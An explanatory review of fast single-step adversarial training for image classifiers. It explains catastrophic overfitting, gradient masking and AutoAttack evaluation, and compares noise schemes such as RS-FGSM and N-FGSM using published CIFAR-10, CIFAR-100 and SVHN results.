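# Regularizers and noise schemes that prevent catastrophic overfitting in fast adversarial training

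## Single-step adversarial training and how it collapses

Adversarial training makes an image classifier resistant to small, deliberate changes in its input. Before each update of the network's weights, an attack algorithm alters the training images to raise the network's error, and the network then trains on the altered images. Fast adversarial training needs less computation because it alters the images with one gradient step, where the standard method takes seven or ten. In some settings the resulting models are nearly as robust as those trained with the standard method. In others, the network loses almost all its resistance to strong attacks within about one pass through the data (an epoch), while remaining resistant to the weak attack used in training. Researchers call this failure catastrophic overfitting, and most work on fast adversarial training since 2020 has been an attempt to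 prevent it.

### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

An adversarial example is an image that an attacker has changed slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offers a simple explanation for why such images exist. Digital images usually store each pixel value in 8 bits, so brightness comes in steps of 1/255. A classifier should ignore changes smaller than that, but in a linear classifier they can add up to a large change in the output. If the classifier has n weights of average magnitude m, and an attacker shifts every pixel value by ε in the direction of the sign of its weight, the output moves by εmn. The effect therefore grows with the number of values, and even a 32×32 colour image has 3,072 of them.

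Deep networks are linear enough for the same trick to work. Goodfellow and colleagues raised a convolutional network's error rate to 87.15% with a shift of 0.1 on preprocessed images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs.

The perturbation budget ε is the largest change the attacker may make to any pixel value. On CIFAR-10 the usual budget is 8/255, about 3% of the brightness range. This limit is a convention that makes results comparable. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) use it in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* but concede that robustness of this kind is not the end goal of secure machine learning. A model's clean accuracy is the share of test images it classifies correctly without an attack. Its robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a specified attack, and this share depends heavily on which attack is used, as the collapse shows.

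### Training as a min-max problem

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a problem with two nested parts:

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, x for an image, y for its correct label, δ for the perturbation, E for the average over the data, and L for the loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. The condition ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε means that no entry of δ exceeds the budget ε in absolute value. The attacker solves the inner problem by finding the perturbation that raises the loss most, and the trainer solves the outer problem by finding weights that keep this worst-case loss small on average.

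By Danskin's theorem, if the inner search has found the worst perturbation, the ordinary weight gradient at that perturbed image is a valid direction for improving the whole min-max objective. The theorem's assumptions do not strictly hold for modern networks, but Mądry and colleagues found that training along this gradient worked anyway. The argument still requires a good solution to the inner problem. Finding the exact solution is NP-hard, so every method approximates it.

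The cheapest approximation is the fast gradient sign method, FGSM, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

The input gradient, ∇ₓ L, is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. FGSM uses only the signs of its entries and moves every pixel value by the full budget ε. This attack is optimal when the loss is linear. If g is the input gradient, a perturbation δ changes a linear loss by the sum of the products gᵢδᵢ, one for each pixel value i. The budget limits each δᵢ separately, so the attacker can maximize each product separately by choosing δᵢ = ε where gᵢ is positive and δᵢ = −ε where it is negative. The loss then rises by ε times the sum of the absolute values |gᵢ|, which is the most any permitted perturbation can achieve. FGSM is also optimal for logistic regression, where the loss curves but depends on the image only through one linear score.

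*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) points out that FGSM is guaranteed to find the worst perturbation for a deep network if the input gradient is constant throughout the perturbation budget around the image. This property is called local linearity, meaning that the loss is close to a linear function of the input near the image.

Projected gradient descent, PGD, relies on it much less. It takes several smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient before each one:

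δₜ₊₁ = clip(δₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x + δₜ, y)), −ε, ε)

Clipping moves any entry that exceeds the budget back to the budget's edge. Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with seven steps of size 2/255 and a budget of 8/255, starting from a random point. The first number after "PGD" is the number of steps, so PGD-10 takes ten. PGD-50-10, which is used for testing, takes fifty steps from each of ten random starting points.

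Training time per epoch is roughly proportional to the number of gradients computed per weight update. Ordinary training computes one. FGSM training computes two, one for the attack and one for the weights. PGD training with N steps computes N + 1, so PGD-7 needs eight and PGD-10 needs eleven. PGD-7 training should therefore take about four times as long per epoch as FGSM training. *Fast is Better than Free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) reports 104.94 seconds per epoch for PGD-7 and 25.36 for FGSM on the same hardware, a ratio of 4.1.

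### The signature of the collapse

Mądry and colleagues had already reported that FGSM training at large budgets gave no robustness against PGD. It did reasonably well at small budgets, because the loss was often close enough to linear. Many researchers concluded that the one-step attack was too weak to train on. Wong and colleagues found that the FGSM-trained network does become fairly robust, but then loses that robustness over an epoch or two, which they called catastrophic overfitting.

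Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, define catastrophic overfitting as a sudden rise in accuracy under the weak attack used for training, together with a sudden fall in accuracy under a stronger attack, on both training and test images. In their run with an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, PGD-10 accuracy drops to zero around epoch 13 while FGSM accuracy jumps. Andriushchenko and Flammarion give exact figures for a similar run, in which PGD accuracy fell from 40.1% to 0.0% and FGSM accuracy rose from 43.5% to 86.7% around epoch 23. Until then, the average PGD loss had never exceeded the average FGSM loss by more than 5%, so the single step was solving the inner problem almost as well as the multi-step attack.

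An ordinary training log does not show the collapse. The FGSM-trained network of Wong and colleagues finished with 85.18% clean accuracy but 0.00% accuracy under PGD-50-10. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, repeated the experiment and saw validation accuracy under PGD-10 fall from 45% to 0.5% in a single epoch while clean accuracy rose. Pan's working criterion for the collapse is that PGD-10 accuracy falls by more than 30 points in one epoch and stays below 10% for the next three, while FGSM accuracy remains above 30%.

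Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) note in *SORA* that FGSM accuracy can even exceed clean accuracy. This can happen because FGSM computes its gradient from the correct label and produces a very restricted set of patterns, so a network can learn to recognize the label from the pattern. Mądry and colleagues had already observed this in their FGSM-trained networks and called it label leaking.

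Catastrophic overfitting differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a model does well on its training images and badly on new ones. A collapsed model has overfitted to the single-step attack used in training, and it fails under PGD on both training and new images. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) also distinguishes the collapse from robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images declines gradually.

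Whether the collapse occurs depends heavily on the perturbation budget. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained for 30 epochs on CIFAR-10 and found that plain FGSM training worked at budgets up to 6/255. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli trained for 200 epochs and saw it fail above 5/255. At the standard 8/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured a final PGD-50-10 accuracy of 0.00% for FGSM training and 50.48% for multi-step PGD-10 training over five random seeds.

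### A one-dimensional example

A toy case shows how the full step can become useless. Reduce the image to a single pixel, measure δ in units of 1/255, and let the change in loss relative to the clean image be

L(δ) = δ − 0.15δ²

At δ = 0 the slope of the loss is 1. Because the slope is positive, FGSM with a budget of 8 moves straight to δ = 8. A linear loss would rise by 8 over that step, but the curvature makes the actual change very different.

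| Perturbation δ | Straight-line prediction | Actual change in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | +2.00 | +1.40 |
| 3.33 | +3.33 | +1.67 |
| 4 | +4.00 | +1.60 |
| 6.67 | +6.67 | 0.00 |
| 8 | +8.00 | −1.60 |

The loss is highest at a perturbation of 3.33, less than half the budget. The full step overshoots this point and lands where the loss is lower than on the clean image. PGD with steps of size 2 does far better. It moves to 2, where the slope is still positive, then to 4, where the slope is negative, and then alternates between the two. After ten steps it is at 4, where the increase in loss is 96% of the maximum possible.

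On this image, FGSM training lowers the loss at δ = 8, where the network already does better than on the clean image. The update ignores the harmful point at 3.33. The training loss would be the same for a much more dangerous curve, such as L(δ) = 5δ − 0.65δ², whose value at the full step is also −1.6 but whose peak, at about 3.85, is +9.6 instead of +1.67. A network could therefore move from the mild curve to the dangerous one without any change in the training loss. Pan measured a similar effect in a full-sized network, where moving the weights from a robust state to the collapsed one hardly changed the training loss but destroyed most of the robustness.

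Real collapsed networks have roughly this shape. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli scaled the FGSM perturbation to different lengths and measured accuracy at each. Before the collapse, longer perturbations reduced accuracy more. Afterwards, accuracy was lowest at about 20% of the full length and recovered as the perturbation grew. The input gradients also became much larger, as they do in the steeper of the two curves above. Teymourian and colleagues found the same pattern in a network trained at 8/255, which failed against FGSM steps of 2/255 but withstood steps of 6/255. They call this "epsilon overfitting" because the network has fitted particular step lengths.

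The example shows that a collapsed network rarely recovers by itself because the attack that should expose the weakness now jumps over it. Researchers still disagree about why the curvature appears and why it appears so suddenly. A one-step attack can also fail without overshooting. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli produced a slower collapse with a single step of DeepFool, an attack that adapts the size of its perturbation to each image, and the perturbations shrank until they were harmless.

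### Gradient masking

The collapse is a case of gradient masking, in which a model looks robust only because its input gradients don't lead an attack to harmful perturbations. Tramèr and colleagues described the danger three years before the collapse had a name. They observed that training on a single-step attack can reach a loss near zero in two ways. In the first, no perturbation within the budget raises the loss much, so the network is robust. In the second, harmful perturbations exist, but the loss curves so sharply near each image that the single step misses them. They describe the second outcome as the model learning to generate weak perturbations instead of defending against strong ones.

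They tested this on an Inception v3 image network that Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio had adversarially trained with a single-step relative of FGSM on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs. The single-step attack achieved 19% of an iterative attack's loss on an ordinary Inception v3, but only 7% on the adversarially trained one. The attack was weaker because the gradients pointed in unhelpful directions, not because they had vanished; their average size was larger than in the ordinary model (0.17 against 0.10).

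The adversarially trained network had an error rate of 26.6% on single-step perturbations computed on the network itself, but 36.3% on those computed on a different, undefended network. An attacker who knows the weights should do at least as well as one who does not, so this result strongly suggests that the gradients are misleading. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) proposes a more direct measure, the error of the linear approximation around each image, which requires no particular attack.

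Attacks with more steps are better at overcoming gradient masking, but a few extra steps may not be enough. After the collapse in Pan's runs, the network's accuracy rose to 86% under a three-step PGD attack, but a ten-step attack (PGD-10) broke it.

Vanishing gradients can also make a network look more robust than it is. Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient shrinks toward zero as the network's confidence in the correct class approaches certainty. Eventually the computer rounds the gradient to exactly zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) tested a published defence for which nearly every entry of the input gradient was zero and PGD accomplished little. They then divided the network's output scores by a constant, which doesn't change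 its decisions, and the same attack measured its robustness much more accurately.

### AutoAttack

In response, Croce and Hein built AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that run without tuning to the defence. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

| Attack | How it searches | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| APGD on cross-entropy | PGD that adjusts its own step size | 100 steps, one run |
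| APGD on the targeted DLR loss | the same search, toward chosen wrong classes | 100 steps for each of 9 classes |
| Targeted FAB | looks for the smallest change that crosses a class boundary | 100 steps for each of 9 classes |
| Square Attack | random changes in square patches, using only the output scores | 5,000 queries |

APGD, or Auto-PGD, starts with a step size of twice the budget. At fixed checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss so far has stopped improving. After each halving, it resumes from the best point found. The DLR (difference of logits ratio) loss divides the gap between the correct class's score and a wrong class's score by another gap between scores. Multiplying all the scores by a constant doesn't change this ratio, so the loss avoids the vanishing-gradient problem just described. Square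 Attack uses no gradients, so misleading gradients do not affect it.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. Robust accuracy was lower than the original paper reported in all but two cases, and more than ten points lower for 13 models. They recommend AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence, but don't claim that it is the strongest possible attack.

### The usual test beds

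Most experiments on fast adversarial training use small images. CIFAR-10 contains 32×32 colour photographs in ten classes, CIFAR-100 has images of the same size in 100 classes, and SVHN contains digits cropped from pictures of house numbers. Tiny-ImageNet has 64×64 images in 200 classes. The network is usually ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network with shortcut connections between layers, or its close variant PreActResNet-18.

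In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) ran more than twenty methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet with identical networks and schedules, so the results can be compared directly. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, their strongest multi-step reference, which uses an exponential moving average of the network's weights during training, reached 50.49% accuracy under AutoAttack and 82.36% on clean images. The corresponding AutoAttack figures, which Pan and Yao reprint, are 26.90% on CIFAR-100 and 19.77% on Tiny-ImageNet. Even this multi-step method leaves about half of the CIFAR-10 test images open to attack, and more than 70% of those in the other two sets.

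Findings on small images do not always carry over to large ones. On full ImageNet, Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw no collapse in plain FGSM training at budgets of 2/255 and 4/255, which earlier work on ImageNet had also used.

Remedies for catastrophic overfitting change the random noise added before the attack, the attack step, the training loss, or the model's weights. Wong and colleagues used noise to start FGSM from a random point inside the perturbation budget, and many later methods keep some form of that random start.

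## Choosing the random noise

A random start adds no gradient computation to FGSM training, and at the standard CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 it can raise robust accuracy from zero to 46%. The two main schemes are RS-FGSM, which keeps the combined noise and attack within the perturbation budget, and N-FGSM, which uses more noise and lets the total exceed the budget. Researchers broadly agree on how well these schemes work, but not on why noise helps.

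### RS-FGSM

Wong and colleagues got the idea from "free" adversarial training, an earlier method that uses each gradient computation to update both the perturbation and the weights. It also starts each batch of images with the perturbation from the previous batch. There is little reason to expect a perturbation computed for other images to be a good start, yet the resulting networks withstood PGD. Wong and colleagues guessed that the benefit came simply from not starting at the clean image.

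RS-FGSM treats each training image as follows:

1. Draw a random number η between −ε and ε for every pixel value, with all numbers in that range equally likely.
2. Compute the input gradient at the noisy image x + η.
3. Move every pixel value by α in the direction of the gradient's sign. The recommended step is α = 1.25ε.
4. Clip the total perturbation, noise included, to the budget.

As a formula:

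δ = clip(η + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x + η, y)), −ε, ε)

With a budget of 8/255 and a step of 10/255, a pixel value with noise of −6/255 and a positive gradient ends with a perturbation of +4/255. If the noise is +5/255 instead, the sum is 15/255, and clipping reduces it to 8/255. With this step, about five eighths of the perturbations end at the edge of the budget and the rest fall inside it.

Wong and colleagues compared several starts and steps on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, averaging over three runs.

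| Starting point | Step | Clean accuracy | PGD-50-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| Previous batch's perturbation | 8/255 | 86.02% | 42.37% |
| Random noise | 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random noise | 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random noise | 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |

Even the unrelated perturbation from the previous batch prevented the collapse, as suspected. The step size mattered just as much. In a finer sweep from 1/255 to 16/255, robust accuracy rose steadily up to a step of 10/255, and every step above 11/255 ended in collapse. The recommended step size is therefore close to the range where training collapses.

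The type of noise also affects robustness. In 2017, Tramèr and colleagues moved every pixel value by exactly half the budget in a random direction, then took an FGSM step of the other half. Wong and colleagues tested this version ten times on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with a budget of 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Robust accuracy averaged 34.58%, with a standard deviation of 36 points, so some runs worked and others failed. Uniform noise over the whole budget raised the average to 72.92%. Combining uniform noise with a step of the full budget, ε, raised it to 86.21% and reduced the standard deviation to less than one point.

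They also checked that the robustness was not due to a weak test. For small MNIST networks, a solver can determine exactly whether any permitted perturbation changes the predicted label. At a perturbation budget of 0.1, it certified 96.8% of images as robust for the network trained with RS-FGSM and 96.7% for the one trained with PGD. The solver could not handle larger networks, or these networks at the full budget of 0.3.

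Wong and colleagues concluded that RS-FGSM is as effective as PGD training, but in their own CIFAR-10 experiments, PGD-7 training with the same accelerated techniques reached 50.69%, more than four points above the best RS-FGSM result. RS-FGSM had matched only an older published figure of 45.80%, which was for a different network.

The method also fails at budgets only slightly larger than the standard one. Andriushchenko and Flammarion used a step size of 1.25ε and found that the random start raised the largest budget at which FGSM training works from 6/255 to 9/255. At 10/255, robust accuracy was zero. Stopping training before the collapse recovered some of the accuracy, but at 16/255 the network reached only 22.24%, compared with 30.65% for PGD-10 training.

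### N-FGSM

De Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, attributed this limit to counting the noise as part of the attack. The two then share one budget, so more of one leaves less for the other. They proposed treating the noise as data augmentation, like random crops and flips. The attack then starts from the noisy image with its own full budget around it, and the noise can be as large as training requires.

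The resulting method, N-FGSM, draws η uniformly between −k and k for every pixel value and computes

δ = η + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x + η, y))

The default settings are k = 2ε and α = ε. The method does not clip δ to the budget. As Teymourian and colleagues point out, it only clips each pixel value to the valid brightness range, so a pixel at 250 cannot go above 255. They also warn that a 2020 method by Schwinn, Raab and Eskofier has the same name and also omits the clipping to the budget. At a budget of 8/255, training can change a single pixel value by as much as 24/255, and it changes about half the values by more than the 8/255 that an attacker is still allowed at test time.

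De Jorge and colleagues ran the method with and without clipping the perturbation to the 8/255 budget. Clipping reduced robust accuracy significantly, and the drop grew with the amount of noise. To find out why, they compared the final perturbation with what the noise alone would have produced, and found that clipping removed much of the FGSM step.

If the gradient's sign at each pixel is independent of the noise there and the step size is ε, clipping removes a quarter of the step on average when the noise goes up to ε, and half when it goes up to 2ε. This happens because values that the noise has already pushed toward the edge have little room left to move. With the larger noise, many values start outside the budget, and clipping returns them to the same edge with or without the attack. A clipped version of N-FGSM would therefore train largely on random noise. In a separate experiment, de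 Jorge and colleagues found that training on noise alone gives some robustness at small budgets and very little at larger ones.

### Does noise help by shrinking the perturbation?

Wong and colleagues thought that noise helped by making the training perturbations more varied. Plain FGSM changes each pixel value only by −ε, 0 or ε, so a network trained with it might become robust only to changes of those sizes. In support, they ran PGD on a network that had catastrophically overfitted and found that the harmful perturbations lay further inside the budget than they did for a network that had not.

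Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this idea by training with PGD-10 but pushing every entry of the finished perturbation to −ε or ε, so that training included no values in between. The network reached 50.64% accuracy under PGD-50-10, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD-10 training. A network can evidently become robust without these intermediate values, provided that the attack is good enough.

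They proposed instead that the random start works by making the perturbation smaller. The noise sometimes points against the gradient and cancels part of the step, and when it points the same way, clipping removes whatever exceeds the perturbation limit. A smaller perturbation helps because a one-step attack relies on a linear approximation of the loss, and the error of that approximation grows roughly with the square of the perturbation's size.

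If this is right, plain FGSM with a slightly shorter step should do as well as RS-FGSM, and it did. With early stopping in all three cases, FGSM training with a step of 7/255 and no noise reached 45.35%, compared with 45.60% for RS-FGSM and 36.35% for FGSM with the full step of 8/255. Andriushchenko and Flammarion concluded that randomness is "not important per se".

The size of each method's perturbation is easy to work out. Assume again that the noise and the gradient's sign are independent, and consider one pixel value whose gradient is positive; the negative case is its mirror image. Write u for the noise divided by ε, which is uniform between −1 and 1, and a for the step divided by ε. For steps between 0 and 2ε, the RS-FGSM perturbation is the smaller of u + a and 1, in units of ε. Averaging its square over all values of u gives

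mean squared size = ε² (1/3 + a²/2 − a³/6)

N-FGSM has no clipping, so the mean square of the sum is the mean square of the noise plus that of the step. The cross term averages to zero:

mean squared size = k²/3 + α²

| Method | Mean squared size per pixel value | Its square root at ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | ε² | 8.0/255 |
| RS-FGSM, step ε | 0.67ε² | 6.5/255 |
| RS-FGSM, step 1.25ε | 0.79ε² | 7.1/255 |
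| RS-FGSM, step 2ε | ε² | 8.0/255 |
| N-FGSM, default settings | 2.33ε² | 12.2/255 |

The RS-FGSM rows fit the shrinkage explanation well. The recommended step gives a typical change of 7.1/255, which is why Andriushchenko and Flammarion chose 7/255 for their test without noise. At a step of 2ε, every value ends at the edge of the budget regardless of the noise, so the perturbation is as large as plain FGSM's and training collapses in the same way.

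N-FGSM does not fit the explanation that noise stabilizes training by making perturbations smaller. Its perturbations have more than twice the mean squared size of plain FGSM's, yet training remains stable. The part of the perturbation along the gradient's sign isn't smaller either, since it averages ε in both methods.

De Jorge and colleagues' experiments with different amounts of noise show the problem even more clearly. The table lists their CIFAR-10 results at 8/255 next to the size that the formula predicts for each setting.

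| Noise k | Step α | Mean squared size | Clean accuracy | PGD-50-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | ε | 1.00ε² | 86.41% | 0.00% |
| 0.5ε | ε | 1.08ε² | 81.54% | 47.93% |
| 0.5ε | 1.25ε | 1.65ε² | 82.81% | 0.00% |
| ε | ε | 1.33ε² | 81.57% | 48.16% |
| ε | 1.25ε | 1.90ε² | 77.32% | 49.68% |
| 2ε | ε | 2.33ε² | 80.58% | 48.12% |
| 2ε | 1.25ε | 2.90ε² | 76.49% | 49.77% |

Adding noise of half the budget to plain FGSM makes the perturbation slightly larger and prevents the collapse. With a step of 1.25ε, that much noise doesn't prevent collapse, but doubling it makes training stable again, even though it also makes the perturbation larger. A step of 1.5ε with noise up to ε collapses, although its mean squared size, 2.58ε², is below that of the last row. Size alone therefore doesn't determine whether training collapses. A longer step and more noise both increase the size, but a longer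 step makes collapse more likely and more noise makes it less likely.

Shrinkage still explains RS-FGSM well, where clipping makes the size of the attack depend on the noise, but it cannot fully explain why noise helps.

### Smoothing and variety

De Jorge and colleagues suggest that noise affects the network's loss surface. In each epoch the network trains on a new noisy copy of every image, so training lowers the loss in a neighbourhood around each image instead of at one point. A sharp bump in the loss near an image raises the training loss on some of the copies, so training tends to flatten it. Earlier theoretical work linked training on noisy inputs to a penalty on functions that change too quickly.

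Their measurements are consistent with this. At the end of training, the loss surface around a test image was badly distorted for FGSM and RS-FGSM but nearly linear for N-FGSM. The N-FGSM surface resembled the one produced by GradAlign, which explicitly penalises nonlinearity. Input gradients stayed small under N-FGSM, as they did under PGD-10 training, but grew by several orders of magnitude when FGSM or RS-FGSM collapsed. N-FGSM's perturbations for a given image also kept a recognisable pattern from the early epochs to the last.

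But these measurements can't establish the cause, because any network that avoids the collapse would have a smooth loss surface and small gradients. An experiment with Gaussian noise is somewhat more informative. De Jorge and colleagues repeated nine combinations of noise and step, replacing the uniform noise with Gaussian noise of the same standard deviation. Robust accuracy changed by less than 0.3 points in every case, including the one that collapsed. This is consistent with noise working by smoothing, in which case its amount should matter more than the exact shape of its distribution.

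In 2026, Teymourian and colleagues offered a different explanation, closer to the original idea of Wong and colleagues. They argue that training with perturbations of a fixed size causes epsilon overfitting, in which the network fits particular step lengths. In their view, noise makes the sizes more varied, so the network cannot memorise one. They add that doubling the noise range multiplies the volume of possible noise patterns by 2^3072 for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 pixel values. They accept that clipping shrinks RS-FGSM perturbations, but argue that only variety can account for N-FGSM.

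The number of pixel values is also a problem for this explanation. Individual values vary a great deal under N-FGSM, but the variation averages out over 3,072 of them. Under the same independence assumption as before, the length of the whole perturbation varies by only about 1% between draws, and its extent along the gradient's sign by about 2%. Training at 8/255 would therefore almost never include the equivalent of an FGSM step of 2/255, the kind of attack that breaks a collapsed network. If variety helps, it must be variety in the pattern across pixels, which is harder to distinguish from smoothing.

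De Jorge and colleagues also varied the perturbation size directly, multiplying each RS-FGSM perturbation by a random factor between 0 and 1. This baseline, which they call RandAlpha, avoided collapse at every budget they tested. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with WideResNet-28-10, a 28-layer network with much wider layers than ResNet-18, RandAlpha reached 39.37% robust accuracy and N-FGSM reached 49.53%, while RS-FGSM collapsed to zero. RandAlpha's result is consistent with both variety and shrinkage as explanations, because the random factor also halves the perturbation on average.

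Teymourian and colleagues provide little direct evidence that variety helps. Their method, SORA, adapts the step size during training and also varies it at random from pixel to pixel. On medical images, switching off the random variation lowered PGD-10 accuracy only from 45.56% to 45.35%, whereas switching off the adaptive step size lowered it to 17.23%. The random start remained in place throughout, so the experiment doesn't rule out a benefit from variety.

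Smoothing fits the N-FGSM results best of the three explanations, but it doesn't predict how much noise a given step requires. Pan objects more broadly that random starts and other changes to the attack help in practice but don't explain where the weights go during a collapse or why further training fails to bring them back.

### Results across budgets

De Jorge and colleagues compared the methods at budgets from 2/255 to 16/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and up to 12/255 on SVHN. They trained PreActResNet-18 for 30 epochs (15 on SVHN) and averaged the results over three runs. The table gives accuracy under PGD-50-10, except in the last column, which gives the clean accuracy of the N-FGSM network.

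| Data | Budget | FGSM | RS-FGSM | N-FGSM | PGD-10 training | N-FGSM, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4/255 | 67.11% | 66.12% | 67.09% | 68.29% | 88.44% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 0.00% | 46.08% | 48.12% | 51.33% | 80.58% |
| CIFAR-10 | 12/255 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 36.43% | 39.93% | 71.46% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 27.67% | 32.22% | 63.18% |
| CIFAR-100 | 4/255 | 39.70% | 38.36% | 39.50% | 40.59% | 64.00% |
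| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 0.00% | 0.01% | 26.46% | 28.55% | 54.90% |
| CIFAR-100 | 12/255 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 18.95% | 21.20% | 46.06% |
| CIFAR-100 | 16/255 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 14.34% | 16.59% | 37.91% |
| SVHN | 4/255 | 13.61% | 71.28% | 72.53% | 74.76% | 94.54% |
| SVHN | 8/255 | 0.26% | 0.00% | 45.63% | 53.95% | 89.56% |
| SVHN | 12/255 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 26.13% | 37.65% | 81.48% |

Noise is unnecessary at 4/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where plain FGSM does as well as N-FGSM and slightly better than RS-FGSM. The perturbation size at which RS-FGSM fails depends on the dataset. It works at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 but not on CIFAR-100, and on SVHN it has already collapsed at 6/255, with 0.11% robust accuracy compared with 58.42% for N-FGSM.

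N-FGSM did not collapse at any of these budgets. On CIFAR-10 it also avoided collapse at 20/255 and 24/255, though at 24/255 the network correctly classified only 40.16% of clean images and 15.30% of images under attack. Two-step PGD training was less stable, even though it computes an extra gradient. At 16/255 on CIFAR-10, its accuracy under attack averaged 9.60%, with a standard deviation of 13 points.

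N-FGSM avoids the collapse but is still less robust than multi-step training. On CIFAR-10, its gap to PGD-10 training grows from about one point at 4/255 to four and a half at 16/255. On SVHN, the gap is eight points at 8/255 and more than eleven at 12/255. N-FGSM's accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 is 44.36% at 8/255 and 19.00% at 16/255, so its robustness is real but smaller than the table's figures imply, especially at 16/255.

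N-FGSM also avoided catastrophic overfitting on a longer training schedule, but it did show ordinary robust overfitting. Its robust accuracy at 8/255 peaked at 48.48%, then gradually declined to 36.56% by the end. The short schedule had reached 48.12%, so even the best checkpoint from the longer schedule was only 0.36 percentage points better.

### The cost in clean accuracy

N-FGSM has somewhat lower clean accuracy than RS-FGSM. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, its network classified 80.58% of unattacked images correctly, compared with 84.05% for RS-FGSM, but its robust accuracy was two points higher. Training with PGD-10, the multi-step method N-FGSM is meant to replace, gave a similar clean accuracy of 80.71%.

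Most of the drop in clean accuracy comes from the attack step. In the experiments with different noise levels, doubling the noise from ε to 2ε at a step of ε lowered clean accuracy by one point, while lengthening the step from ε to 1.25ε lowered it by about four. De Jorge and colleagues explain that a random direction raises the loss far less than the FGSM direction does. The longer step also raised robust accuracy by about one and a half points, but they judged that this did not justify the drop in clean accuracy and kept α = ε.

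Training with a larger perturbation budget than the one used in testing has a similar effect. An N-FGSM network trained at 12/255 and tested at 8/255 reached 50.23% robust accuracy, two points more than one trained at 8/255, but its clean accuracy fell to 71.46%. RS-FGSM can't be used this way because it collapses when trained at 12/255.

Noise up to ε was enough at the standard budget on CIFAR-10, where it gave the same robust accuracy as noise up to 2ε and one more point of clean accuracy. The default of 2ε provides a safety margin for larger budgets and other datasets, where de Jorge and colleagues found that smaller noise did not always prevent catastrophic overfitting.

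Catastrophic overfitting can reduce clean accuracy more than the noise used to prevent it does. On CIFAR-100 with a perturbation budget of 16/255, the RS-FGSM network overfit catastrophically and classified 20.38% of clean images correctly, compared with 37.91% for N-FGSM.

### When the defaults need changing

De Jorge and colleagues present N-FGSM as a method that needs little tuning, and its defaults worked in most of their experiments. On PreActResNet-18, they changed the noise only for SVHN at 12/255, where they used 3ε. WideResNet-28-10 was harder to train. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, RS-FGSM overfit catastrophically on this network but did not on the smaller one. N-FGSM needed noise of 4ε on CIFAR-10 at 16/255, and a shorter step of 8/255 on SVHN at 10/255 and 12/255.

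GradAlign, the explicit penalty, had more trouble on SVHN with WideResNet-28-10. De Jorge and colleagues could not find a competitive setting for it at any budget of 6/255 or above. They strengthened the penalty, shortened the step and tried both together, but some or all of the runs produced networks that gave nearly the same output for every image. At 6/255 GradAlign averaged 39.53%, with a standard deviation of 15 points, against 53.00% for N-FGSM. They say that GradAlign may need more tuning there. With PreActResNet-18, it worked on SVHN without difficulty and reached 57.34% at 6/255, about one point below N-FGSM.

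On full ImageNet, plain FGSM collapsed to 0.08% at 6/255, while RS-FGSM reached 16.49% and N-FGSM 17.12%. N-FGSM's advantage was small and depended on some adjustment. De Jorge and colleagues used a step of 4/255 instead of the full 6/255, and a learning-rate schedule they had found by accident while debugging. The schedule did not help the other two methods.

If N-FGSM collapses on new data, these experiments suggest adding more noise or shortening the step, though neither is certain to work. On PathMNIST, a set of medical images, N-FGSM's default settings left only 1.90% accuracy under AutoAttack. Teymourian and colleagues searched for better settings for several fast methods and found none that worked well on both PathMNIST and CIFAR-10.

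## Choosing the direction and size of the attack step

FGSM uses only the signs of the input gradient, so a pixel value that barely affects the loss moves as far as one that affects it strongly. It also moves every value by the full budget, even if the loss peaks before the end of the step. Several methods keep the single-step attack but change its direction, by limiting how far pixel values with weak gradients move, or adjust its length. Most of these methods add little to the training time because they reuse gradients that FGSM training computes anyway.

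### Dropping weak gradient components

*ZeroGrad* (Golgooni, Saberi and colleagues, 2021) proposed a method of the same name that leaves the pixel values with the smallest gradients out of the attack step. Like RS-FGSM, it starts from uniform noise within the budget. It then ranks the components of each image's input gradient by absolute value, sets a fixed share of the smallest to zero (35% on CIFAR-10), and takes the sign step with the rest. Pixel values whose gradients were set to zero keep their random noise. The others move by 2ε and are then clipped to the budget, so they all end at its edge.

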